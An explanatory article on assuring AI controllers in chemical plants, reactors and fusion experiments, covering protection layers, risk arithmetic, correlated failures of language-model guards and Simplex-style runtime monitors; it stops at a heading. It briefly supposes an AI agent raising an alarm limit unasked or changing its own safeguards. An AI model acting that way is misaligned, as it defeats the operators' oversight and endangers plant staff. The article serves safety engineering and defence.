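# Testing the safety of AI control systems with layered defences, red-teaming and replay

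## AI systems that control hazardous processes, and three ways to test them

An AI controller is a learned model or AI agent whose outputs change the state of a process, either directly or through lower-level equipment. Engineers now use such controllers to set valves in chemical plants and heating beams in fusion experiments, and some companies let AI agents run commands on live computer systems. A wrong command can injure people or wreck equipment. Unlike a conventional controller, which follows rules that an engineer wrote and can read, a learned controller gets its behaviour from training, and nobody can list in advance everything it will do. The people who run it therefore need other grounds for confidence, and they can get some from independent protection layers around the AI, red-teaming (a deliberate search for conditions under which the system fails) and the replay of recorded events.

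### The control loop

Nearly all automatic control uses the same loop, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). Operational technology means programmable systems that monitor or change physical equipment. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares the value with a target, called the set point, calculates a correction and sends it to an actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor. The actuator changes the process, the sensor measures the result, and the loop repeats, within milliseconds in some systems and minutes in others. Loops can also be nested, with an outer loop calculating the set point that an inner loop holds. An AI in the outer loop can therefore cause a dangerous state by choosing an unsafe set point, even if it doesn't control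 any actuator directly.

In an invented example, a reactor vessel in a chemical plant must stay below 150 °C. The reaction inside gives off heat and speeds up as it warms, so above that temperature it may run away, producing heat faster than the cooling can remove it. The sensor is a temperature probe, and the actuator is a cooling-water valve. The learned controller is a neural network that engineers trained on a simulator of the plant. Every few seconds, it reads the temperature and sets the valve.

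### Advice and action

The same network could instead show an operator a suggested valve setting without moving the valve. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) grades this difference on a five-level scale in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for 2023 to 2027. At level 0 the plant uses no AI, and at level 1 the AI helps with matters that do not affect safety or control. At level 2 it recommends actions that could affect safety, and a person vets them and carries them out. At level 3 the algorithm decides and operates while a person supervises, and at level 4 nobody supervises. The step from level 2 to level 3 is the most important, because below level 3 a bad output has to get past a person before anything moves.

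The NRC also distinguishes automation from autonomy. A reactor protection system that trips when a reading crosses a fixed limit is automation, because someone wrote down both the limit and the response. An autonomous system learns both through training, so an inspector has to run experiments to check them instead of reading a written rule.

In December 2025 nine government agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. This joint guidance covers machine learning, large language models and AI agents. It sorts their uses by the Purdue model, a standard way of dividing an industrial site into levels, from the equipment up to the head office.

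| Level | What sits there | AI uses the agencies list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Data for training models and for spotting deviations |
| 1 | Local controllers for one process or line | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2 | Control-room systems for one process or line | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to operators |
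| 3 | Site-wide supervision and data archives | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
| 4–5 | Business and office networks | Workflow, analytics and threat detection, including language models and agents |

Almost everything in the right-hand column is advice. Models come close to acting on the process only at level 1, where their jobs are modest. The learned controller on the reactor vessel has no obvious place in the table, although real plants already run similar controllers.

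The agencies' main advice on such controllers is to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays in the AI's response. When an AI directly influences control, they warn, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They recommend safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors and other points at which a person can step in, as well as a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. Language models, they say, "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. They advise operators to try an AI system first on test equipment, then on realistic non-production systems with real hardware in the loop, and only then in production. All of this advice is voluntary. On 1 May 2026, CISA and partner agencies followed it with guidance on AI agents that act with little human intervention, in which they recommend starting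 with lower-risk tasks, according to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman.

"Limit" is weaker than "forbid", and it probably has to be. NIST calls human oversight essential in most safety-critical operations, but notes that people may be unable to meet the timing some processes demand. When a control loop runs faster than a person can think, people can oversee it only by choosing its goals and limits beforehand.

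### Learned controllers in use

The clearest case is plasma control at DIII-D in San Diego. DIII-D is a tokamak, a machine that holds hot plasma in a magnetic field for fusion research. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga, Butt and colleagues, 2025) describes five experiments there with a framework called PACMAN. In one, a reinforcement-learning controller, which had learned by trial and error in a simulator, set the heating power directly, subject only to limits that engineers had hard-coded. In another, a model predicted an instability about 200 milliseconds ahead, early enough to change the plasma and avoid it, according to Nuclear News's *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026). The whole framework typically runs in about 20 milliseconds, whereas a focused human operator responds "on the order of seconds", according to Rothstein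 in Hale's *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (2026).

Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes how a team in Idaho adjusted the power of PUR-1, a low-power reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. The team began with an ordinary digital control loop, which involves no learning, and then added a reinforcement-learning model that ran inside a software simulation of the reactor. The resulting controller, which was partly learned, moved one auxiliary control rod to smooth out small fluctuations in power. The reactor's own safety systems kept full control throughout.

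Chemical plants have the longest record. At ENEOS Materials' plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, operators of a distillation column used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes, because conventional control could not hold the liquid level steady while making good use of waste heat. The automation company Yokogawa trained a reinforcement-learning algorithm, FKDPP (Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming), on a simulator of the column. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that for six months operators read the algorithm's suggestions and typed in the ones they accepted. In January and February 2022, the algorithm controlled the valves directly for 35 days without operators taking over. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted the system after a field test of almost a year, and reported that it used 40% less steam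 than manual control. The system has now run for more than four years.

In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall the column's operators phoning during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. Staff now describe the model's reliability as 100%. This is a customer's praise published by its supplier, Yokogawa, which also sponsored the Control Global article. Neither account gives the number of times an alarm or interlock (a device that blocks or stops an unsafe operation) had to act, which a safety engineer would want to know first.

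The method is nevertheless spreading to larger sites. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several FKDPP agents now directly control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. According to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*, the engineers trained the agents on a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the existing plant's safety functions.

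At each of these sites, the learned component works inside an older, simpler system. ENEOS kept its alarms and interlocks, and the plant's Yoshiro Sakura told Control Global that the AI "was never the only safety barrier".

### Nine classes of failure

What those barriers have to cope with depends on what goes wrong. For the invented vessel, the possibilities fall into nine classes:

1. Sensor or hardware fault: the temperature probe sticks at a safe reading while the vessel heats up, or the cooling valve jams.
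2. Wrong response in ordinary conditions: the readings are correct, the situation is common, and the controller closes the valve anyway.
3. Unfamiliar conditions: a new feedstock releases heat faster than anything in the training data.
4. Drift: scale builds up in the cooling pipes over months, and the same valve opening removes less heat than it did when the model learned.
5. Regression after an update: engineers retrain the controller to save water, and the new version mishandles a start-up that the old one managed well.
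6. Deliberate attack: an intruder feeds the controller false temperatures or tampers with its training data.
7. Action outside instructions: an AI agent with access to the plant's software raises an alarm limit that nobody asked it to touch.
8. Silent failure of a protection layer: the emergency cooling valve has rusted shut, and nobody knows because nobody has needed it.
9. Common-cause failure: the controller and the emergency shutdown read the same probe, and one bad probe disables both.

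The classes overlap. Scale building up in the pipes counts as drift, but once it has weakened the cooling enough, the conditions become unfamiliar. A careful attack may look exactly like a faulty probe from the control room. The classes are still worth separating because a method that finds one can miss another. For example, retesting a controller after every update should catch many regressions but will never reveal a rusted valve.

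CISA and its partners list drift, attack and unreliable decisions among the risks of AI in industry. They also warn that operators who rely on the AI can lose the skill of running equipment by hand. If the operator is meant to take over in an emergency, the operator is a protection layer. That layer may already have failed unnoticed if the operator has not run the vessel manually for three years.

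### The three methods

A protection layer is a device, program or person meant to stop a hazardous event after the controller has failed to. It is independent if it works regardless of what caused the event and which other layers have failed. The vessel might have a second temperature probe, wired to a relay that opens an emergency cooling valve before the temperature reaches 150 °C and sharing no software with the controller. An operator who watches a screen fed by the controller's own probe would not be an independent layer, since a stuck probe would mislead both the operator and the controller. Checking the layers shows whether anything will stop an accident if the controller gets it wrong. This doesn't require knowing why the controller went wrong, which is a large advantage with a neural network. The layers themselves also need testing. Most sit idle for months, so engineers schedule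 proof tests to check whether they still work.

In red-teaming, people or programs search for conditions in which the system fails. For the vessel, a program could run the controller in a simulator thousands of times while varying the feed temperature, the noise on the probe and the delay in the valve, and record every combination that pushes the temperature past 150 °C. People might try to get false readings into the plant's network. A failure found this way is reliable evidence if the simulator is accurate or the engineers can reproduce the failure on real equipment. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because its value depends on how thorough and skilful it was. The search has to be repeated because the controller and the plant both change. CISA and its partners recommend regular red-teaming even for an AI system that only forecasts maintenance.

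In a replay test, engineers feed a recording of real events into a system to see what it would have done had it been in control. Suppose a pump failed at the vessel one night last winter and the operators only just saved the batch. Engineers can run that night's readings through the current controller to check whether it would have handled the failure. In open-loop replay, they record the controller's outputs, but those outputs don't affect the recorded temperatures. If the controller opens the valve earlier than the operators did, the recorded temperatures from then on will be higher than the real ones would have been. Closed-loop replay uses a simulator to let the controller's outputs change what happens next, so its results are only as accurate as the simulator. Both kinds need good records, ideally the timestamped inputs and outputs that the agencies advise operators to keep.

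### Preventing, containing and detecting

Preventing a failure means the controller never sends the wrong command. Containing one means the wrong command goes out but nobody gets hurt. Detecting one means only that someone finds out, perhaps in a simulator months beforehand or perhaps the morning after. Protection layers contain failures, while red-teaming and replay detect them and can prevent them only if people act on the results. If a red team finds a lethal sequence of feed temperatures, the vessel is no safer until someone retrains the controller, narrows its operating range or adds a protection layer.

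Safety engineers made a similar distinction long before AI. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) use fire as an example. A designer can try to eliminate the hazard by removing fuel and sources of ignition, or can mitigate it with a fire suppression system. With mitigation, the failure of the suppression system becomes a new hazard to manage.

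Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum of ways to assure the safety of learned systems. At one end, engineers seek confidence in the AI itself through its development, analysis and testing. At the other, they do not count on the AI for safety at all and rely on simpler guards around it, which they can understand almost completely. Bloomfield and Rushby lean towards guards because they consider near-complete understanding of a learned component infeasible. However, they point out that a guard has to perceive the danger. A thermometer is enough for the reactor vessel, but a guard for a self-driving car has to recognise the other vehicles on the road, which is hard to do without machine learning.

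## Independent protection layers and the failures they share

The guards that Bloomfield and Rushby favour are much older than machine learning. Nuclear engineers call the idea behind them defence in depth. They assume that any safeguard will eventually fail, so they put another one behind it. In *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advised the International Atomic Energy Agency, described five levels. The first aims to prevent abnormal operation, and the second detects and corrects it. The third consists of safety systems for accidents that the designers foresaw, the fourth of measures for managing worse accidents, and the fifth of emergency plans for people who live nearby.

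A guard can work with much less information than the controller needs. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of protection envelopes in nuclear plants, which are limits on pressure, temperature, neutron flux and flow. A protection system can enforce those limits without a detailed model of the core, which keeps it simple enough to check.

Process engineers draw the same idea as an onion. Ed Marszal, president of the safety consultancy Kenexis and a member of a US process-safety standards committee since 1994, describes the usual version, with the process in the middle. Around it are the ordinary control system and its operators, then devices that prevent an accident once control has failed (alarms, relief valves, automatic shutdowns), then devices that limit the harm from an accident, such as water sprays. The outermost layers are the plant's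 own fire brigade and the town's.

AI developers have been slower to think this way. None of the corporate and national AI safety frameworks that Bloomfield and Rushby examined in 2024 mentioned guards or defence in depth. They relied on red-teaming and adjusting the model itself, which the two engineers compare to the fox guarding the henhouse.

### Layer of protection analysis

Process engineers use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to estimate whether there are enough protection layers, which an onion diagram doesn't show. LOPA is a rough calculation that takes one accident scenario at a time. For the reactor vessel in the earlier example, one scenario might be that the controller lets the temperature climb, nothing stops it, the reaction runs away and the vessel bursts.

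The analyst first estimates how often the initiating event happens. Suppose the controller causes a dangerous temperature excursion once every ten years, or 0.1 times a year.

Next, the analyst lists the vessel's three layers and gives each a probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it fails when needed. The first is an alarm that prompts the operator to turn on the cooling by hand. This fails one time in ten (0.1), mostly because the operator is busy, confused or late. The second is an automatic trip that opens the emergency cooling valve, and it fails one time in a hundred (0.01). The third is a pressure relief valve that vents the vessel before it can burst, and it also fails one time in a hundred.

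The analyst may count a layer only if it meets four conditions. It must suit the scenario. A relief valve too small for a runaway reaction doesn't count, even if it opens as designed. The layer must be testable, with records kept of the tests. The plant must protect it from tampering and unannounced changes. It must also be independent of the event that started the scenario and of every other layer on the list.

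If all three layers pass, the analyst multiplies:

0.1 excursions a year × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 accidents a year

That is one accident per million years. The company adds or improves a layer if the result exceeds the rate it has decided to tolerate.

If an AI that causes one excursion a year replaces the conventional controller, the risk rises tenfold, even though the alarm, trip and relief valve work as well as before. The accident rate becomes 1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 per year, or one accident per 100,000 years.

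The starting figure of 0.1 a year is a convention based on IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries. Under the standard, analysts may not assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about once in eleven years. Most companies round this to 0.1 a year, as Marszal explains in another episode of the Kenexis podcast. He admits that the figure is pessimistic about hardware, since at that rate a small plant with 100 control loops would have about ten dangerous failures a year. He defends it partly because people often alter ordinary control loops without a formal review. Anyone who wants to claim a lower rate has to design and maintain the loop as a safety-critical system.

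The rule only stops analysts from being too optimistic about a controller. It is not evidence that a neural network fails as rarely as 0.1 times a year, and an analyst who copies that figure from a company handbook is assuming what still needs to be shown. Conventional control loops have decades of operating history across thousands of plants, while a learned controller may have only a few years at one plant and may fail in entirely different ways.

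The multiplication also works only when demands on the layers are rare. Process engineers usually set the limit at one a year. If the AI caused an excursion every week and the trip broke, the next excursion would come within days, probably long before the next proof test. The accident rate would then depend mostly on how often layers break, and the product above would no longer describe it.

### Credit for the ordinary control system

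An AI controller will usually sit in or just above the plant's ordinary control system, which already contains some protective functions. IEC 61511 limits how many of these functions engineers can count as protection layers and how much risk reduction they can claim for each. According to Kenexis, they can claim at most a tenfold reduction for one function (a PFD of 0.1). In any one scenario, they can count up to two layers that pass through the control system, or only one if the cause also passes through it.

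Marszal's example is a fired heater, in which a burner heats liquid as it flows through tubes. If the flow stops, the tubes may overheat and burst. The control system can sound an alarm when a tube gets too hot, and it can turn the burner down to a minimum flame when the flow drops. If a pump with its own manual switch fails, engineers may count both functions as protection layers. But if the control system's own flow loop fails, they may count only one. That would probably have to be the alarm, because the minimum-flame function is likely to read the same flow sensor that has just failed.

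The limit of two matches the results of fault trees. A fault tree is a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of part failures that could cause it, so it counts shared parts properly. Marszal finds that two functions with separate sensors, circuit cards and valves that share only the processor can together reduce the risk a hundredfold but never a thousandfold. A standby processor doesn't help much, because it takes over only when the system detects that the main one has failed, and the two share firmware and wiring.

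For the vessel, this means that if the AI runs in the ordinary control system, its failure uses up one of the two places. The operator alarm takes the other, so a software check on the AI's commands in the same system would earn no credit in this calculation, however well it worked. The automatic trip has to run on separate equipment.

### Is a badly behaved AI only unreliable?

Some safety engineers think the worry about the AI itself is misplaced. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, argue that using AI in a hazardous process is often more a reliability problem than a safety problem. If a conventional safety function stands behind the AI, strange behaviour by the AI will trigger that function and stop the process, which costs money but hurts nobody. Engineers can then use the most capable model available, because they no longer need to prove that it is safe.

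They use a car to illustrate this. Adaptive cruise control and blind-spot warnings make driving smoother, and a clever model could do both jobs well. Neither has to be safe in itself as long as collision avoidance is, and collision avoidance could run on radar and simple rules. The resulting advice is to look first for system designs that don't require anyone to trust the AI.

Winther and Fredriksen describe two plants. One has a verified and adequately independent safety function, while the other relies on its ordinary control logic alone to keep the process safe. In the first plant, they would add a monitor that returns control to the old logic when the AI performs badly, mainly to keep the AI from triggering the safety function too often. In the second, the same monitor has to prevent the accident, and whether it can depends on how fast the process moves.

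Even in the better plant, safety depends partly on reliability. Winther and Fredriksen write that safety there "will be as before", but this is true only if the AI makes no more demands on the safety function than the old controller did. The number of excursions a year measures reliability and is also the first factor in the accident rate. Their monitor therefore contributes to safety, even though they introduce it to keep the plant running.

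The same multiplication can favour AI. A learned controller that holds the temperature steadier than people do might cause one excursion in a hundred years, and the vessel would be ten times safer with the same layers. But companies often install these controllers to save energy or raise output, which can mean running closer to the limits. An excursion that starts closer to 150 °C gives the operator less time to respond to the alarm, so the alarm's PFD may rise along with the number of demands.

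Frequent stops also give people a reason to weaken the protection layers. Marszal notes that because restarting a fired heater is slow and expensive, some companies delay the automatic trip to give the process a chance to recover. That can be reasonable when the tubes would survive for hours. But if an AI trips a plant every month, the people running it have a strong motive to lengthen such delays or switch the trip off for a while.

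More basically, some processes have no place for an external safeguard. John McDermid and colleagues at the University of York have adapted for AI the hierarchy of controls used in occupational safety. The original hierarchy ranks removing a hazard highest and physical safeguards lower. Instructions and protective clothing come last because they rely on people doing the right thing every time. The York version distinguishes controls on a system's visible behaviour from controls inside the model. The vessel's trip and relief valve are controls on visible behaviour. They respond to temperature and pressure, and would work the same way whether a person, a neural network or a simple thermostat were in charge. Retraining the network so that it stops closing the valve on a hot vessel would be a control inside the model.

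An outside control needs a measurable sign of danger that appears early enough to act on. The York group's sepsis case has no such sign. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, which doctors treat with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Researchers have trained reinforcement-learning systems to recommend the doses. A dose within the usual range can still be wrong for a particular patient, and by the time the patient's blood pressure or organs show the harm, the drug has already acted.

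Some reinforcement learning systems for sepsis treatment used only the patient's current condition and could recommend a sudden large change in vasopressor dose, whereas clinicians raise and lower it gradually. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2020), Yan Jia and colleagues at York changed the learning method so that the system recommended fewer sudden changes. A simple limit outside the model could also block the largest jumps, but not a dose that was within the limit and still wrong. A doctor who reviews every recommendation is a protection layer of a sort, but relies on much the same chart as the model and may be in a hurry.

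So Winther and Fredriksen's argument holds for plants like the vessel, as long as someone keeps counting the demands, but it is much weaker where harm occurs before any instrument can detect it.

### What the standards cover

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with safety functions such as the vessel's trip. Its main standards were developed for hardware that wears out and software that people write to a specification, and AI fits neither description well. The fullest guidance so far is the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). According to the report, mature functional-safety standards don't deal with AI, and some forbid it.

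The report sorts uses of AI by how close they come to a safety function:

| Usage level | Where the AI is |
|---|---|
| A | Inside the safety system, making decisions or running diagnostics |
| B | Used only to develop the safety system |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside it, and kept apart so well that it has no effect |

It also sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under the existing standards. Class II technology needs extra methods. For Class III, the committee knew of no methods that would reduce the risk enough. It suggests that deep learning models are more likely to fall into Class II or III.

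The AI controller on the vessel fits level C, although the independent trip behind it may make it look like level D. The committee's example of level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act, as this controller does. The official scheme therefore covers the tenfold rise in risk, and the AI that causes it needs its own safety requirements.

This classification also conflicts with one attraction of the Winther and Fredriksen design, which is that the AI can keep learning while it runs the plant. They argue that this is acceptable because the safety function treats the AI as a black box. The technical report allows learning during operation only at level D. At level C, training has to finish before the system goes into service. The committee has the better case, because a controller that keeps learning can change its demand rate after the analyst has recorded it.

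A technical report sets no requirements, but its planned successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, will. BSI, the British standards body, says the project is needed because existing general standards do not fully cover AI in safety-critical systems, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. Part 1 contains the requirements, and its scope includes non-AI safety functions that keep an AI system safe, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body. Work was still under way in 2026. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will give worked examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April. For now, engineers who put a learned controller in a plant mostly have to extend rules written for conventional equipment.

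### When two layers share a part

The arithmetic so far has assumed that the layers fail independently. Suppose instead that the vessel's alarm and trip read the same temperature probe, which has a 0.005 chance of being stuck at a safe reading when an excursion occurs. Each layer's failure rate already includes this chance, so taken separately, the alarm still fails one time in ten and the trip one time in a hundred.

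Sharing a probe makes the alarm and the trip much less reliable as a pair. If they were independent, both would fail with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. With the shared probe, both fail whenever the probe does, which alone contributes 0.005. When the probe works, the rest of the alarm still fails with a probability of about 0.095 and the rest of the trip with a probability of about 0.005, and their product adds a little under 0.0005. The total is about 0.0055, five and a half times the analyst's figure.

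The risk is even higher if the controller also reads the same probe. A stuck probe then causes the excursion and disables both the alarm and the trip, leaving only the relief valve. If the probe sticks once in 100 years, this scenario alone would produce an accident every 10,000 years.

| Case | Excursions a year | Chance that every layer fails | One accident in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller, independent layers | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 1,000,000 years |
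| AI controller, independent layers | 1 | 0.00001 | 100,000 years |
| Conventional controller, alarm and trip share a probe | 0.1 | 0.000055 | 180,000 years |
| AI controller, alarm and trip share a probe | 1 | 0.000055 | 18,000 years |
| Stuck probe misleads controller, alarm and trip | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10,000 years |

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 had this structure. An automatic function called MCAS pushed the nose down because of a bad reading from a single sensor, which measured the wing's angle to the airflow. Bloomfield and Rushby blame the requirements and hazard analysis, which did not deal properly with a fault in that sensor. The pilots were supposed to be the next layer, but the same bad reading also set off a false stall warning in the cockpit, which made it harder for them to step in.

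A shared probe at least appears on a drawing. Many common causes don't. Two separate probes of the same model may have the same manufacturing defect, or the same technician may miscalibrate both on the same afternoon. To allow for causes that they can't list, engineers use the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming introduced for nuclear plants in the 1970s. They assume that a fraction β of each device's failures comes from causes that disable all the similar devices at once. If each of two identical devices fails with probability q, then both fail with a probability of roughly

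βq + ((1 − β)q)²

Two identical trips, each with a PFD of 0.01, would fail together once in 10,000 demands if they were independent. With β at 5%, the first term (shared failures) is 0.0005 and the second (independent failures) is about 0.00009, so the pair fails about six times as often as it would if the trips were independent. A third identical trip would shrink the second term almost to nothing but leave the first unchanged. Beyond two devices, adding more of the same kind helps very little, so engineers have to reduce β instead.

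The model's weak point is β. Common-cause failures are too rare at any one plant to measure, so engineers estimate β from checklists about separation, diversity and maintenance, and typically use values of a few per cent. The simple version of the model also assumes that a common cause always disables every device, which is sometimes too pessimistic. It is still much better than multiplying the individual failure probabilities, which treats β as zero.

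### Programs that fail on the same inputs

The problem is harder for software because it doesn't wear out. Two copies of one program will make the same mistake on the same input. In the 1970s and 1980s, some computer scientists hoped to get round this by having separate teams each write a program from the same specification. If the teams made their mistakes independently, the programs would almost never fail together.

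John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities worked separately, but from the same specification, to write 27 versions of a program that decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million randomly generated inputs.

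Individually, the programs were reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the inputs, when only about 130 such inputs would be expected if each program had failed independently at its own rate. On two inputs, eight programs failed. The programmers had not copied from one another, but some inputs were harder than others, and different people made mistakes on the same ones.

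Diverse software is still useful, since two versions failed together far less often than one version failed alone. But the result means that nobody can calculate how often two programs will fail together by multiplying their failure rates just because different people wrote them. Critics sometimes point out that the programmers were students and the task was small, so the exact failure rates may not carry over to other projects. But professionals also struggle with hard cases, so their programs can fail together too.

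### One language model guarding another

The same question now matters for AI agents that work on live computer systems. A thermometer can't detect a dangerous line of code, so developers often have a second language model check what the first one does. How much protection this second layer adds depends on whether the two models make different mistakes, and the measurements so far are discouraging.

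*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also had more similar errors, so using better models as guards will not necessarily make the guards more independent.

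More recent studies also found that language models tend to make the same errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made predictions on 568 forecasting questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The typical range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a legal question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote doesn't identify which model is right.

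These studies measure errors on exam questions and forecasts, so they give only indirect evidence about what happens when one model guards another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested a task closer to a guard's in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They gave 15 open-weight models, from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, the same lists of true and false claims and counted how often two models accepted the same false one. If a checker accepts the same false claim as the model it checks, an observer sees only that they agree, just as when both are right. In some comparisons, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

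Their formula for this is the general version of the shared-probe calculation. If two checkers fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and their failures have correlation ρ, then they both fail with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the product of the two failure probabilities, and the second is the effect of shared causes. With the vessel's figures of 0.1 and 0.01, the shared probe corresponds to a correlation of only 0.15, which makes joint failure five and a half times as likely as it would be with independent layers. Gorbett and colleagues, using one method, found an average correlation of 0.26 between models from different families. If two guards with the same failure rates as the alarm and the trip were that strongly correlated, they would both fail with a probability of nearly 0.009. The better guard alone fails with a probability of 0.01, so the other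 would add almost nothing.

Choosing a guard from a different company reduces the correlation, which was 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. But the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This is because the models were wrong so often that chance, the first term of the formula, accounted for about half of their joint errors. A more accurate guard would have helped more than a less similar one. At the low failure rates that a hazardous process requires, however, nearly all joint failures come from the correlation.

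Gorbett and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal activity, hoping to find signs of false claims that didn't appear in the output. Joint acceptance of false claims fell from 13.3% to 9.1%, but the whole gain came from greater accuracy. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the written answers. The York distinction between inside and outside is therefore a poor guide to independence, because two controls can act in different places and still miss the same failures.

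Measuring such blind spots normally requires knowing the right answers, which operators of a live system seldom do. Gorbett and colleagues partially solve this by asking both models about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, they have certainly made a shared error, and it can be detected without knowing which claim is true. In the comparison with the 37% figure, this check alone could show that at least 11% of the accepted claims were false. It can't detect the more worrying case, in which both models consistently accept the same falsehood.

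### Reducing shared causes

Designers can do much to reduce shared causes of failure if they look for them. IEC 61511 requires them to assess whether the layers are independent, how much they differ in kind, how far apart they are physically, and which common causes remain. Marszal's rule of thumb is that any two functions in the same control system should have separate sensors, circuit cards and valves.

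The cheapest improvement on the vessel is to give the alarm and the trip separate probes. If the probes are the same model and one failure in ten has a shared cause, the chance that both layers fail drops from 0.0055 to about 0.0014. A trip that measures pressure instead of temperature should do better still, since a fault that makes a thermometer misread is less likely to affect a pressure gauge. This is a stronger kind of diversity than Knight and Leveson tested, because their programmers all solved the same problem with the same information, whereas a pressure gauge measures a different quantity.

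The process itself can defeat such a design. A sticky product might block the pipe to the pressure gauge and the inlet of the relief valve in the same week, and the standard warns about this kind of coincidence. People can also cause shared failures. A technician who forgets to turn back a bypass switch shared by several devices can leave most of the protection layers disabled. Having different staff maintain the two probes, or maintaining them on different days, costs very little and removes one way for both to fail together.

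An AI controller can introduce a shared cause of failure that a thermostat cannot, because it may be able to change its own safeguards. If an AI agent has write access to the alarm settings, one bad decision can both cause the excursion and silence the alarm. The layers are then not independent, even if every sensor and cable is separate. The remedy is to keep the trip off any network that the agent can reach, so that only a person with a key can change the trip limit. Winther and Fredriksen's design likewise requires that neither the AI nor its monitor can interfere with the safety function.

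When a language model has to serve as the guard, its designers should first test it on real examples with known answers to measure how often it misses the guarded model's mistakes. They should use that figure in the calculation instead of the guard's average error rate. Adding more models is a poor substitute for this measurement. Gorbett and colleagues cite an experiment in which nine leading models, acting as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent judges would. A fixed rule about which files or commands an agent may use is much cruder than any of those judges, but it won't be fooled by the same persuasive mistake because it doesn't consider the agent's reasons.

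## Runtime monitors that take control away from the AI

An emergency trip usually ends the batch, which is expensive, so a plant benefits from an earlier, milder intervention. A runtime monitor checks the AI controller's state or commands during operation and can overrule the controller, usually by handing the process to a simpler one that keeps it running. Winther and Fredriksen's monitor, for example, returns a plant to its old control logic. A monitor in the vessel's ordinary control system does not count as a protection layer, but if it works, the trip has to act less often.

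### The Simplex architecture

Many of these monitors follow the Simplex architecture, which engineers at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s to make software upgrades less risky. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory that never installed an improvement that had worked in a pilot plant, because the last change to the control code had taken the whole process down and the line manager didn't want to risk that again. Having several computers vote doesn't solve this problem. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the rest outvote them and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade the majority and the new software has a bug, the system fails.

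Simplex instead lets the new software run the process for as long as something simpler can still rescue it. With an AI controller in the role of the new software, each cycle goes like this:

1. The sensors measure the state of the process.
2. The AI controller proposes a command.
3. The monitor checks whether the fallback controller could still keep the process safe if that command went ahead.
4. If it could, the command goes to the actuators. If not, the fallback controller takes over.
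5. The fallback stays in charge until the process is well inside safe limits, or until a person gives control back to the AI.

The fallback can be much worse at the job than the AI. Sha and colleagues compare it to an aeroplane's oxygen mask, which is a poor substitute for a pressurised cabin but keeps the passengers alive. They demonstrated the idea with an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a motor keeps balancing it, and invited audiences to put bugs into the control program while it ran.

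### Calculating when to switch

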